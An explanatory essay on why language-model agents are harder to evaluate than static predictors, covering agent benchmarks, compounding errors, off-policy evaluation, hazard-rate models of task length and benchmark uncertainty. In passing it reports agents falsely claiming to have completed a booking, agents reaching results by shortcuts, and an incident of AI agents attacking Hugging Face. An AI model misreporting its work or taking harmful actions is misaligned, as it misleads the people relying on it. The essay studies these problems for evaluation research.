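# Why language-model agents are harder to evaluate and understand than static predictors

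## What is being tested: a predictor and an agent compared

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Researchers first tested LLMs by giving them a fixed list of questions, comparing each answer with a key and reporting the share that were correct. A model tested this way is a static predictor, meaning that it gives a single answer to each fixed input and its answers do not affect later inputs.

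Developers also run the same models as agents. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control loop around the model. Many papers call the scaffold a harness, as does ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests. The scaffold carries out the actions the model chooses, which can involve files, websites, databases or people, and feeds the results back to the model. This repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out.

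The field has no settled definition beyond that. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) argues that this lack makes agents harder to evaluate and compare, and sorts earlier work along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Interaction with an environment matters most for testing, because an agent's actions can change the conditions it is tested under.

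### Two averages

In a predictor test the tester holds n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an input with its correct label. The score of a model f is

A(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 when the answer matches the label and 0 when it does not. The tester fixes the inputs before the model runs, and every model gets the same ones. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, accordingly describe the classical benchmark as treating the model as a static mapping, which testers can check one sample at a time.

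An agent test needs more machinery. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, an early suite of eight environments on which they ran 27 models, wrote it down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for sequences of decisions under incomplete information. It has these components:

- The states S: everything that is true of the environment at a given moment, such as every row of a booking database.
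- The actions A: whatever the agent can do, such as run a search, edit a file or send a message.
- The transition function T, which gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) from the present state and the action.
- The observations O: the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as a search result or an error message.
- The task instructions U.
- The reward R, the score for the run.

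"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means the agent sees observations, never the full state.

The agent's policy π is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks its next action from the instruction and everything it has seen so far. A run on task u then has the probability

P(run | u, π) = P(s₀ | u) · ∏ₜ P(oₜ | sₜ) · π(aₜ | u, o₀, a₀, …, oₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

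and the agent's score over n tasks is

J(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ E[R(run)], where each run follows P(run | uᵢ, π).

In the first formula, the model f appears once, in the comparison with the label. In the second, the policy π appears in the probability of each run that the tester averages over. Replacing f changes the outputs for the same inputs, but replacing π changes the inputs too, because two agents given the same task may never receive the same observation after their first action.

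A predictor test is the special case of an agent test with one step and no change of state. Both use a fixed list of tasks, so a table of agent scores looks just like a table of exam results. All of the new difficulty comes from what happens during the run, which the table doesn't show.

Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. The analogy conveys the number of parts involved but omits the dependence in the second formula, because engineers choose the road on a test track, while an agent partly chooses the situations in which it is tested.

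Agent evaluation also takes more model calls per result. AgentBench's test set is designed to need around 13,000 calls, about as many as MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. Each call on MMLU yields a graded answer, whereas AgentBench yields 1,091 graded tasks, or about one for every twelve calls. An agent's run can also end in ways that an exam question cannot. Besides normal completion, AgentBench records runs that exceeded the model's context (the amount of text it can take in at once), broke the required format, included an impossible action, or either reached the turn limit or became repetitive.

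### The parts of an agent test, and one short run

A customer-service test shows how the pieces fit together. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built simulated conversations in which an agent must help a customer while keeping to a company's written policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The airline version has these parts:

| Part | What it is | In the airline task |
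|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model itself | The LLM under test |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, memory and control loop around the model | The policy document in the prompt, and the loop that passes tool calls to the booking system |
| Environment | Everything the agent acts on | The booking database and the customer |
| User simulator | A language model that plays the human user | A second LLM with a private instruction |
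| Evaluation harness | Software that hosts the environment, runs the agent, logs the run and calls the grader | The program that loads the database and starts the conversation |
| Grader | The test, rule, model or person that decides success | A comparison of the final database with a goal state |

A predictor test needs only a model, a list of questions and an answer key. Everything in the other rows of the table can change an agent's result even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, warns that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model together. *Transect* (2026), a paper on keeping long agent runs observable, reserves the term "AI system" for the agent plus the infrastructure around it, including the monitors and classifiers that watch or screen its actions.

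The following run is illustrative. In its central part, the only part taken from Yao and colleagues, a change to a basic-economy ticket is refused, and then the ticket is cancelled and a new booking is made.

Before the conversation starts, the evaluation harness loads the database and gives the user simulator an instruction that the agent never sees. The simulator is to play a customer who wants to move a Friday flight to Saturday and will accept a cancellation and a new booking if the airline refuses. The simulator first asks to move the flight. The agent asks for a customer number, looks up the reservation and finds a basic-economy ticket bought that morning. The policy forbids changes to such tickets, so the agent declines. The simulator then asks to cancel and rebook. The agent checks the cancellation rule, which in this illustration allows a refund within 24 hours of purchase. It asks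 the customer to confirm, cancels the reservation, searches Saturday's flights and books a seat.

When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the annotated goal state, which has no Friday reservation and a Saturday reservation with the right passenger and payment. The agent scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. How polite the agent was and how many searches it ran don't affect the score.

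Now suppose the agent cancels before searching, and Saturday turns out to be full. The customer then has no ticket, and the agent faces a problem that no tester wrote.

### What the predictor test takes for granted

Averaging correct answers is a sound way to measure a model when certain conditions hold. The airline run breaks each of them.

1. *The inputs do not depend on the model's answers.* The customer asked for a cancellation only because the agent had refused a change, so the agent's second problem was partly its own product (and a mistake in the first can feed the next).

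2. *There is one answer to check.* A run leaves behind a conversation, a string of tool calls and a final state, and these can disagree: as Anthropic points out, an agent may write that it has booked the flight when the database contains no reservation.

3. *The items do not affect one another.* Question 12 of an exam leaves question 13 as it was, whereas a cancellation changes what every later search and booking can achieve, and it can spill into the next task as well if the evaluation harness fails to restore the database.

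4. *The test is repeatable.* The simulator may phrase its request differently the second time, the agent may pick another tool, and the two runs part ways from there.

5. *The test changes nothing in the world.* A multiple-choice answer leaves no trace outside the score sheet, but an agent does its work by altering records, so testers must either build a mock world for it or accept real consequences.

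*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements for the fourth condition. The study gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and varied the information, reasoning, self-checking, time and model available to the agent across 432 configurations. About 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration, and the rest from changing it. This is a reason to doubt rankings based on a single run, though the figure comes from four tasks and one family of models and could be quite different on another benchmark.

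The environment can also change over time. Zhu and colleagues cite BrowseComp, which tested web-browsing agents on live search results. When other researchers saved the web pages as a fixed collection, they found that a substantial portion of the original tasks could no longer be solved, because sites had vanished or gone out of date.

Static predictors do not meet the conditions perfectly either. Zhu and colleagues note that a language model can give different outputs to the same prompt even on its most deterministic setting, because parallel hardware adds numbers in varying order. In a predictor test, a changed word can make one answer out of thousands wrong, but in an agent's run it can lead the agent to use a different tool, and everything after that follows from the new result.

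Test designers can restore some of the conditions, including the single answer. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training tool-using agents, explains that each customer instruction in τ-bench is written so that only one final outcome complies with the policy. Conversations that took different routes can therefore be graded by a simple database comparison. In this respect an agent can be easier to grade than a chatbot, since nobody has to judge an essay. But this method works only if the designers have foreseen every legitimate outcome. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a flight-booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader marked it as a failure.

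Another fix is to score individual steps. Mohammadi and colleagues describe T-Eval, a framework that compares the agent's next tool call with the expected one at each step. This restores something like an answer key, but an agent loses points if it reaches the goal by a sound route that differs from the reference, which capable agents may do often.

### A coding benchmark and a measure of task length

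SWE-bench Verified tests agents that write software. Each task gives the agent a GitHub issue (a bug report or change request) from a popular Python project, and the grader runs the project's tests on the agent's solution. The agent passes only if its solution makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already worked, so a pass is good evidence, but not proof, that the solution is correct.

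The time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in 2025, is a way of summarising results across many tasks. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success as tasks get longer:

P(success on a task of length t) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is one half. A horizon of two hours means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

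### The case for evaluating agents differently

*Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems*, a work-in-progress paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, defines agentic evaluations as those with complex tasks that require interaction with an environment, and contrasts them with question-and-answer tests of knowledge. It claims, too strongly, that nobody had examined how to make agentic evaluations valid (measuring what they are meant to measure), reliable, replicable and efficient to run. In *New paper: AI agents that matter*, Kapoor, Ströbl and colleagues had already called language-model evaluation "a minefield" in 2024 and argued that agent evaluation adds its own pitfalls, with the result that benchmarks reward agents that score well without being useful.

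*Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, a broader survey published by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues in October 2026, argues that evaluators have to examine an agent's whole trajectory (the full record of what it saw, reasoned and did), because an agent with tools can reach a correct result by a shortcut. The survey adds that it is harder to tell which component caused a change in an agent's score. Agents can also be expensive to evaluate. On one benchmark, ExploitBench, several cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not including engineers' time.

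There are also too many records for people to read them all, so evaluators use software that itself needs evaluation. Chen and colleagues describe a recent example, in which the investigators of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face used other agents to search the logs for harmful actions. The investigators acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases. The survey also raises doubts about whether results carry over from one setting to another, and cites a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer on their tasks when they used agent tools.

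Some of these grounds are more specific to agents than others. Cost and doubts about whether results transfer to real work are also problems for static tests, and agents mainly make them worse. The need to examine the trajectory is specific to agents, because a predictor that gives single answers has no trajectory. Neither paper measures how much harder agent evaluation is. The 2025 paper provides definitions and a survey, the 2026 paper is a synthesis, and both rely on other people's experiments for their case.

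Government testers reached a similar view through practice. UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) and its Singaporean counterpart jointly ran several models on public agent benchmarks, mainly to study testing methods. Their report says traditional evaluation methods are insufficient for autonomous agents. It also repeats a lesson from earlier exercises, that small changes in method can greatly affect the results.

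Researchers who agree on the problem disagree about what an agent test should measure. Zhu and colleagues want to measure the language model's own ability to act, so they treat prompts, memory, tools and environments as sources of noise and propose holding them constant in one standard framework. Wiedmann and colleagues consider the configuration part of what is being tested. In their main experiments, the information the agent received affected results more than the size of the model did, so a test that held that information constant would have missed the largest effect they found. A laboratory comparing two models has good reason to side with Zhu and colleagues, but an airline about to put an agent in front of customers needs to know how its particular combination of model and scaffold behaves.

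## How an agent's actions change its inputs and let errors build up

The damage from an agent's mistake, such as the airline agent's early cancellation, depends on how the mistake affects later steps and whether the agent can undo it. The simplest model of a long task includes neither factor.

### The independent-step model

Suppose a task takes T steps, the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, the steps are independent of one another, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Then

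P(success) = p^T

With p = 0.99, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Solving for the length at which success falls to some rate s gives

T = ln s / ln p

so an agent with p = 0.99 reaches the 50% point at about 69 steps, and one with p = 0.995 reaches it at about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage.

On a predictor test, a rise from 99% to 99.5% looks like the tail end of progress. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue from this formula that short tests can make progress seem to slow down while the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially. They also measured how far apart models are. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then a list of words whose numbers it had to add up in one reply. GPT-5 could handle a list of 2,176 words with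 at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, those lengths correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points becomes an eighteenfold difference in length. (The formula magnifies uncertainty in the same way, and any finite test leaves some uncertainty about p.)

Sinha and colleagues use the formula as an illustration and state its assumptions. p^T is too high if mistakes make further mistakes more likely, and too low if the agent repairs its mistakes.

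### When one mistake leads to unfamiliar states

Researchers in imitation learning worked on the first of these problems long before there were LLM agents. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's decisions, such as how to steer a car in a racing game. The obvious way to test the program is as a static predictor, by counting how often it picks the expert's action in situations the expert met. But once the program is driving, a small steering error can take the car to the edge of the track, where the expert never went, so the training data contain no examples of it.

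Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much errors can build up. Suppose each of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, so the worst possible total is T. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all steps. The static test measures ε.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would do and therefore sees what the expert would see. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ.
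2. After that mistake, the learner may be in states that the test never covered. At worst, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T.
3. Adding up over all the steps gives an extra cost of at most T · (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T · Tε.

The result is

cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T counts the chances to make a mistake and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra term is 100. That is the worst possible cost, so 99% accuracy on the expert's states guarantees nothing about the full task. This worst case can actually happen. A learner that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right if placed on the expert's path, scores 99% on the static test and may fail at every step of a real run. Evenly spread errors do less harm, but a learner with a 1% chance of error at each step and no ability to recover still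 spends on average about 37 of its 100 steps off course.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a milder example from Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. The program errs 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous item. When it must use its own previous prediction instead, the example's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

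The 2011 paper also contains a better bound, for an error rate measured on-policy, meaning in the states that the learner's own actions lead to:

cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the proof, the expert starts in control of the whole task and hands it to the learner one step at a time. Each handover raises the total cost by at most u times the chance that the two disagree, and there are T handovers.

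The bound then depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. If the expert could correct a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to Tε. With u = 3, the bound in the example above is 3 instead of 100. If a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again. An airline agent that searches the wrong date loses one step, but one that gives up the last seat on a full flight may fail the whole task.

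The two bounds also use different error rates. A learner that errs 1% of the time in the expert's states might err 10% of the time in its own, and the second bound uses the higher figure. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called DAgger to lower the error rate in the learner's own states. The learner acts, the expert marks the right action in every state the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. Developers of LLM agents now often use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts and so also practices in the situations its mistakes produce. The T²ε result is therefore a poor forecast for such agents, but it does show that a test on someone else's states can't rule out a very bad outcome.

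### Why recorded runs cannot be re-scored for a new agent

Developers collect thousands of recorded runs and would like to reuse them. If an old agent has handled 10,000 customers, it would be cheap to estimate from those records how a new agent would have done. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as estimating the new agent's expected score J(π_new) from the old agent's runs, without running the new agent in the real environment. Simply averaging the recorded scores doesn't work, because that estimates the old agent's score.

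The standard correction is to give more weight to runs that the new agent would have been more likely to produce. The probability of a run contains factors for the environment and factors for the agent. The environment's factors are the same for both agents and cancel, which leaves

W = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | history) / π_old(aₜ | history)

Multiplying each recorded score by its W and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the new agent's average score, as long as the old agent had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

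The difficulty is that W varies enormously. Each ratio averages 1, but its second moment (the average of its square) is above 1 whenever the agents differ. If the second moment is 1.1 at every step, whatever came before, then after 100 steps

E[W²] = 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800

A small difference between the agents is enough to reach 1.1, such as when the old agent chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one picks the first about 66% of the time. By a common rule of thumb, n weighted runs carry about as much information as n / E[W²] fresh runs of the new agent, so the 10,000 records carry less information than a single fresh run.

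*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem and describes the variances of single steps as accumulating multiplicatively. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error can grow as 2^H for a task of H steps, and that a popular variant with lower variance can still need a number of runs that grows as 2^H. Another method weights the reward at each step only by the ratios up to that step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill's *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance, but gives conditions under which it turns exponential growth into polynomial growth. This weighting doesn't help with an agent like the airline's, whose only score comes at the end of the run and is therefore weighted by the full product of ratios.

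Using an old agent's records to evaluate a new agent is harder when the actions are written in language. *The Replay Gap* (2026), a study of systems that switch from one model to another partway through a run, points out that an LLM agent's actions are text of any length. The old agent would almost never have written the new agent's exact words, so the records hardly cover the new agent's actions. In the study's measurements, an early switch to a stronger model made the run depart from the record almost immediately.

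*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* instead avoids the weights by training a model to imitate the environment, so that the new agent can act inside the imitation. The imitation must be accurate in states that the old agent seldom reached, where it has the least data.

#### What replay can still show

A recorded state is a fixed input, so a tester can find out exactly what a new agent would do next in that state. *Guides That Cause Actions* (2026) uses this in a test of 5,293 steps from 541 tasks, taken from successful runs on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena. A given model gets the same score on the test every time. Each step pairs a sentence of guidance with an action. When the researchers supplied the correct sentence, the accuracy of the model's action rose from 42% to 68%, and when they supplied the sentence from a different step, it fell to under 6%. Live websites change between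 runs, which would have made this comparison less clear. But because the steps come from successful runs, the test provides little evidence about what a model does after a serious mistake.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) proposes a compromise for testing agents that operate a phone's screen. While the model's actions match the recorded ones, the test keeps the model's own reasoning in the history. When they differ, the test uses the recorded history instead. The model therefore sees a history closer to its own, but the test also puts the model back on the correct path after every mistake, which won't happen in real use.

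Replay may be enough for ranking models. *AgentVQA* (2026), an offline test of visual tasks, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on SpatialWorld, where models act in simulated environments. On the most closely matched category of questions, the rank correlation was 0.895 (1 would mean an identical order). This is the best evidence here that a static test can substitute for an interactive one, which could save developers a good deal of money when choosing between models. However, it covers only one category and 12 models, and two tests can rank models the same way but give very different success rates. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of web agents, Online-Mind2Web, as showing that much of the reported progress disappeared outside controlled offline tests.

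Records also can't show how an agent would handle situations that never came up, such as a call from an angry customer. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared automated judges that read recorded runs with a judge that set up situations and watched how the agent responded. The judges with only the records could reach a verdict in 54% to 56% of cases, compared with 92% for the interactive judge. Of the 144 cases that human reviewers had labelled as failures, a language model reading the records identified 12, an agent reading the records identified 46, and the interactive judge identified 87.

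### Do language models' errors feed on each other?

The T²ε result shows only that errors can compound. To test whether they do in LLMs, Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning, so a model can fail only by making mistakes as it carries out the steps. At the start, the model receives a dictionary that gives a number for each word. At each turn, the researchers supply one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

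Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If accuracy per step were a constant p, making the chance of an error-free run p^T, then p could be no more than about 95.5%. But p was not constant, because accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

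Models could be getting worse because the text in front of them was growing longer, or because their own earlier mistakes were causing new ones. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does matter. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

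Larger models handled longer tasks better. The largest, with over 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but their accuracy still dropped as the researchers added errors to it. A test of single steps on clean inputs would give these models top marks and miss this drop, which makes it hard to predict an agent's behaviour from single steps.

Reasoning models are an exception. When Qwen3 models "think", which means writing out intermediate reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every previous answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. They also note that the models' earlier reasoning was absent from the history, and that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Showing only the most recent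 turns also helped models that don't think, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on older turns.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in tasks more realistic than adding numbers. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled self-conditioning. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because the researchers had to decide what counted, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it doesn't know what else to do. The experiments with rewritten histories give much stronger evidence of cause, but only for the artificial addition task and only for models from 2025. Most agents now run on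 models that reason before they act, so self-conditioning may well be less common than it was.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR's data on tasks of different lengths offer another way to test p^T. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where minutes measure how long the task takes a person. A constant risk of this kind is called a constant hazard, and it gives

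P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. This is p^T with human minutes in place of steps. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% and 50% horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, gives METR's March 2026 figures for the same agent as about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio lies between these two estimates, so this check can't settle much.

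Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to be different. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would leave well under 1%. (Ord's text gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the model's figure for six.)

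In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale. The hazard stays constant during the task if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Ord also pointed out that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long as METR's curve, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. Neither therefore gives a dependable figure for anyone who needs an agent to be 99% reliable.

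A mix of easier and harder tasks can also explain a falling hazard, as Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within every task, but its half-life is one hour on half the tasks in a test and four hours on the other half. Average success is about 28% on four-hour tasks, so a constant hazard overall would predict 8% on eight-hour tasks. The true average is 13%, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier group. The hazard therefore appears to fall across the whole test, even though it is constant within each task.

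Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity is general. In a standard model of tasks that differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with an overall k of 0.6 could come from tasks in which the true k is 0.6 or any higher value, including values above 1, at which the hazard rises. Testing on more tasks of the same kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same tasks can help distinguish a constant hazard from one that rises during a task. Requiring two independent runs to succeed doubles the total hazard. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length does the same, so the success curve for two runs should look like the curve for one run with every length halved. If the hazard rises during a task, the total doubles at less than twice the length, so the two curves lie closer together.

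This method gave no evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's records. It pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models in the older of METR's two data releases. Results from the newer release are less clear. Three of the five leading models that Zhao could check using runs from separate batches showed a rise, but none of ten models did when the analysis kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. Zhao lists several assumptions that the data can't verify, including that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty. A rising hazard could also mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

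The time a task takes humans is a questionable measure of its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the hazard per human minute were constant, a 30-minute task should carry 15 times the risk of a 2-minute one. Ord's half-life remains a useful rule of thumb for task lengths near the 50% horizon. Researchers still dispute how the hazard changes during a task, and the success curve alone can't settle the question.

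### Agents that repair their mistakes

The strongest reason to distrust p^T is that a wrong step often does no lasting harm. For example, a coding agent may write a faulty line, see a test fail, and fix the line. The task then succeeds, even though the first attempt would have been marked wrong on an exam.

A small extension of the model shows how much this can matter. Let q be the chance that an agent on course goes wrong at the next step, and let r be the chance that an agent off course gets back at the next step. Then

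P(on course after T steps) = r/(q + r) + (q/(q + r)) · (1 − q − r)^T

When r = 0, this reduces to p^T. With q = 0.01 and r = 0.2, so that a repair takes five steps on average, the agent has about a 95% chance of being on course after 100 steps, compared with 37% under p^T. The chance is still about 95% after 1,000 steps, so additional steps no longer lower it.

If one mistake in ten is permanent, success drops to about 87% at 100 steps and about 37% at 1,000. The second figure matches p^T for 1,000 steps, where p is the chance of avoiding a permanent mistake at each step, here 0.999. Success still declines exponentially, but the decline depends on a much smaller error rate. This is the condition on u in another form, and it suggests that testers should count permanent mistakes separately from those an agent can undo.

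*The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that published time horizons already reflect self-correction, because METR scores each run as a whole, so recovering from an error counts in the agent's favour. Forecasts that multiply single-step accuracies together, by contrast, ignore self-correction. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their count of completed tasks also leaves it out, and they consider it a promising way to help agents complete longer tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

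How well agents repair their mistakes depends a lot on how they find out about them. An error message from a program is reliable information from outside the model, but asking a model to check its own work is less dependable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of room because the checks took up so much text. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that prompting a model to reconsider can spoil correct answers, and recommends that evaluators record spoiled answers along with repaired ones. In the model above, rechecking that spoils good work at 4% of steps raises q from 0.01 to 0.05, and the agent is then on course 80% of the time instead of 95%.

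SaaS-Bench has 106 tasks in real business software, most of which take more than 100 steps. In 2026, the strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9% of the available partial credit but fully completed only 3.8% of the tasks. Shi and colleagues name weak error recovery as one cause, along with poor planning and losing track of the state of the software. The gap between the two scores doesn't by itself prove that weak error recovery is a cause, because an agent that passes each of four independent checks 44% of the time would pass all four in about 4% of runs, even if no mistake led to another.

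None of these studies measures q and r directly for agents doing ordinary work. Zhao outlines an experiment that would come close, in which agents repeatedly run shortened and full versions of the same task, with errors planted along the way to see whether the agents recover, ignore the errors or make more. Until someone does this at scale, p^T is best treated as a reference point. Agents should do better than p^T if they have good feedback and reversible actions, and will do worse if they build on their own mistakes.

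### Predictors that change their own inputs

Static predictors can influence their inputs too, once people act on their output. Suppose a bank charges higher interest to borrowers its model predicts will default. The higher payments push some of them into default. The next year's data reflect the model's predictions, and a new model trained on those data will change lending again. Researchers call this performative prediction. In the notation of the first section, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) come from a distribution that depends on the deployed model f, much as an agent's observations depend on its policy π.

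Even when a language model gives a single answer, it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An early mistake can therefore lead to more mistakes later in a long answer. The model is static only in the sense that its answer doesn't change the tester's next question.

Predictors and agents therefore differ in degree, and much of the difference is in how quickly feedback arrives. The bank's feedback takes months and involves many borrowers, so the bank can collect new data and test again between model versions. An agent's feedback arrives during the run, often after a single action, so the tester can't update the test before the agent acts again.

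## What tests of the underlying language model leave unknown

The formulas for long tasks all need an accuracy per step, and the easiest one to find is the model's score on a benchmark of single answers. This score is only an average over a fixed set of questions under one prompt, and it doesn't explain why the model succeeds. It is often enough to check that a new version of a model is no worse than the last. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the change in the score matters more than its level for that purpose. A forecast of an agent's success, however, depends on the level.

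### Ten errors in a thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its score is 99%, with a standard error of

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000) ≈ 0.31 percentage points

so the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 98.4% to 99.6%. Few people reading a leaderboard would care about a difference that small. But if each answer were one of 100 independent steps, all of which had to succeed, the chance of completing the task would lie anywhere from about 20% to 68%, with 37% as the central estimate.

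The usual formula for the interval is rough when there are only ten errors. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses an exact method for safety tests. Here, that method would give an accuracy of about 98.2% to 99.5%, or a 16% to 62% chance of completing the task. The tester would need about 20,000 questions to narrow that chance to within five percentage points of 37%. Safety researchers typically have 100 to 500 prompts. In one of the paper's examples, an attack that works on 75 of 150 prompts has a true success rate somewhere between 42% and 58%.

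A larger test would shrink the interval, but even an exact benchmark score can differ from the model's accuracy in the states an agent reaches. If the model is right 99% of the time on the benchmark but 97% of the time in the agent's own states, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 5%, well outside the interval. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which questions were included in the test. Beyer and colleagues make the same point about safety benchmarks, whose prompts need not resemble real ones, so the true uncertainty is probably much larger than the calculated uncertainty.

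### What caused the errors

A 99% score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, doesn't show why the model made its ten errors, and whether they matter for an agent depends on the cause. The problems require reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic. If all ten errors were arithmetic slips, a calculator would remove them. If the model misread the questions, a calculator wouldn't help, and the agent might also misread customers' requests.

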